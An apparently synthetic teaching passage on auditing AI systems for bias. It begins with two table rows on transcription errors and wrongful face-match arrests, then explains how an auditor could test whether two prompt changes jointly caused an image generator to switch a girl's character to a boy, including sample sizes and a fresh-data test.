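| Parents with limited English spoke for children with limited speech | Errors in transcribing their conversations | Migrant and non-migrant families, with and without a disabled child |
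| Arrested people had to prove the match wrong | Days in jail, and whether police checked alibis | Race, gender and income combined |

The girl whose character turned into a boy had asked for shorter hair and darker skin at once, so either change alone might have caused the switch, or only the two together. An auditor could test this by generating pictures of the same character with neither change, each change alone, and both. If about 15% of the pictures show a boy, 500 pictures of each kind would give the auditor roughly an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 9 percentage points.

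The auditor should use new pictures for this test, not the ones that suggested it, because the odd result may have been a fluke. If the test finds nothing, the girl may still be right about what happened to her. The auditor may not have reproduced what she did, and could check by showing her the prompts.
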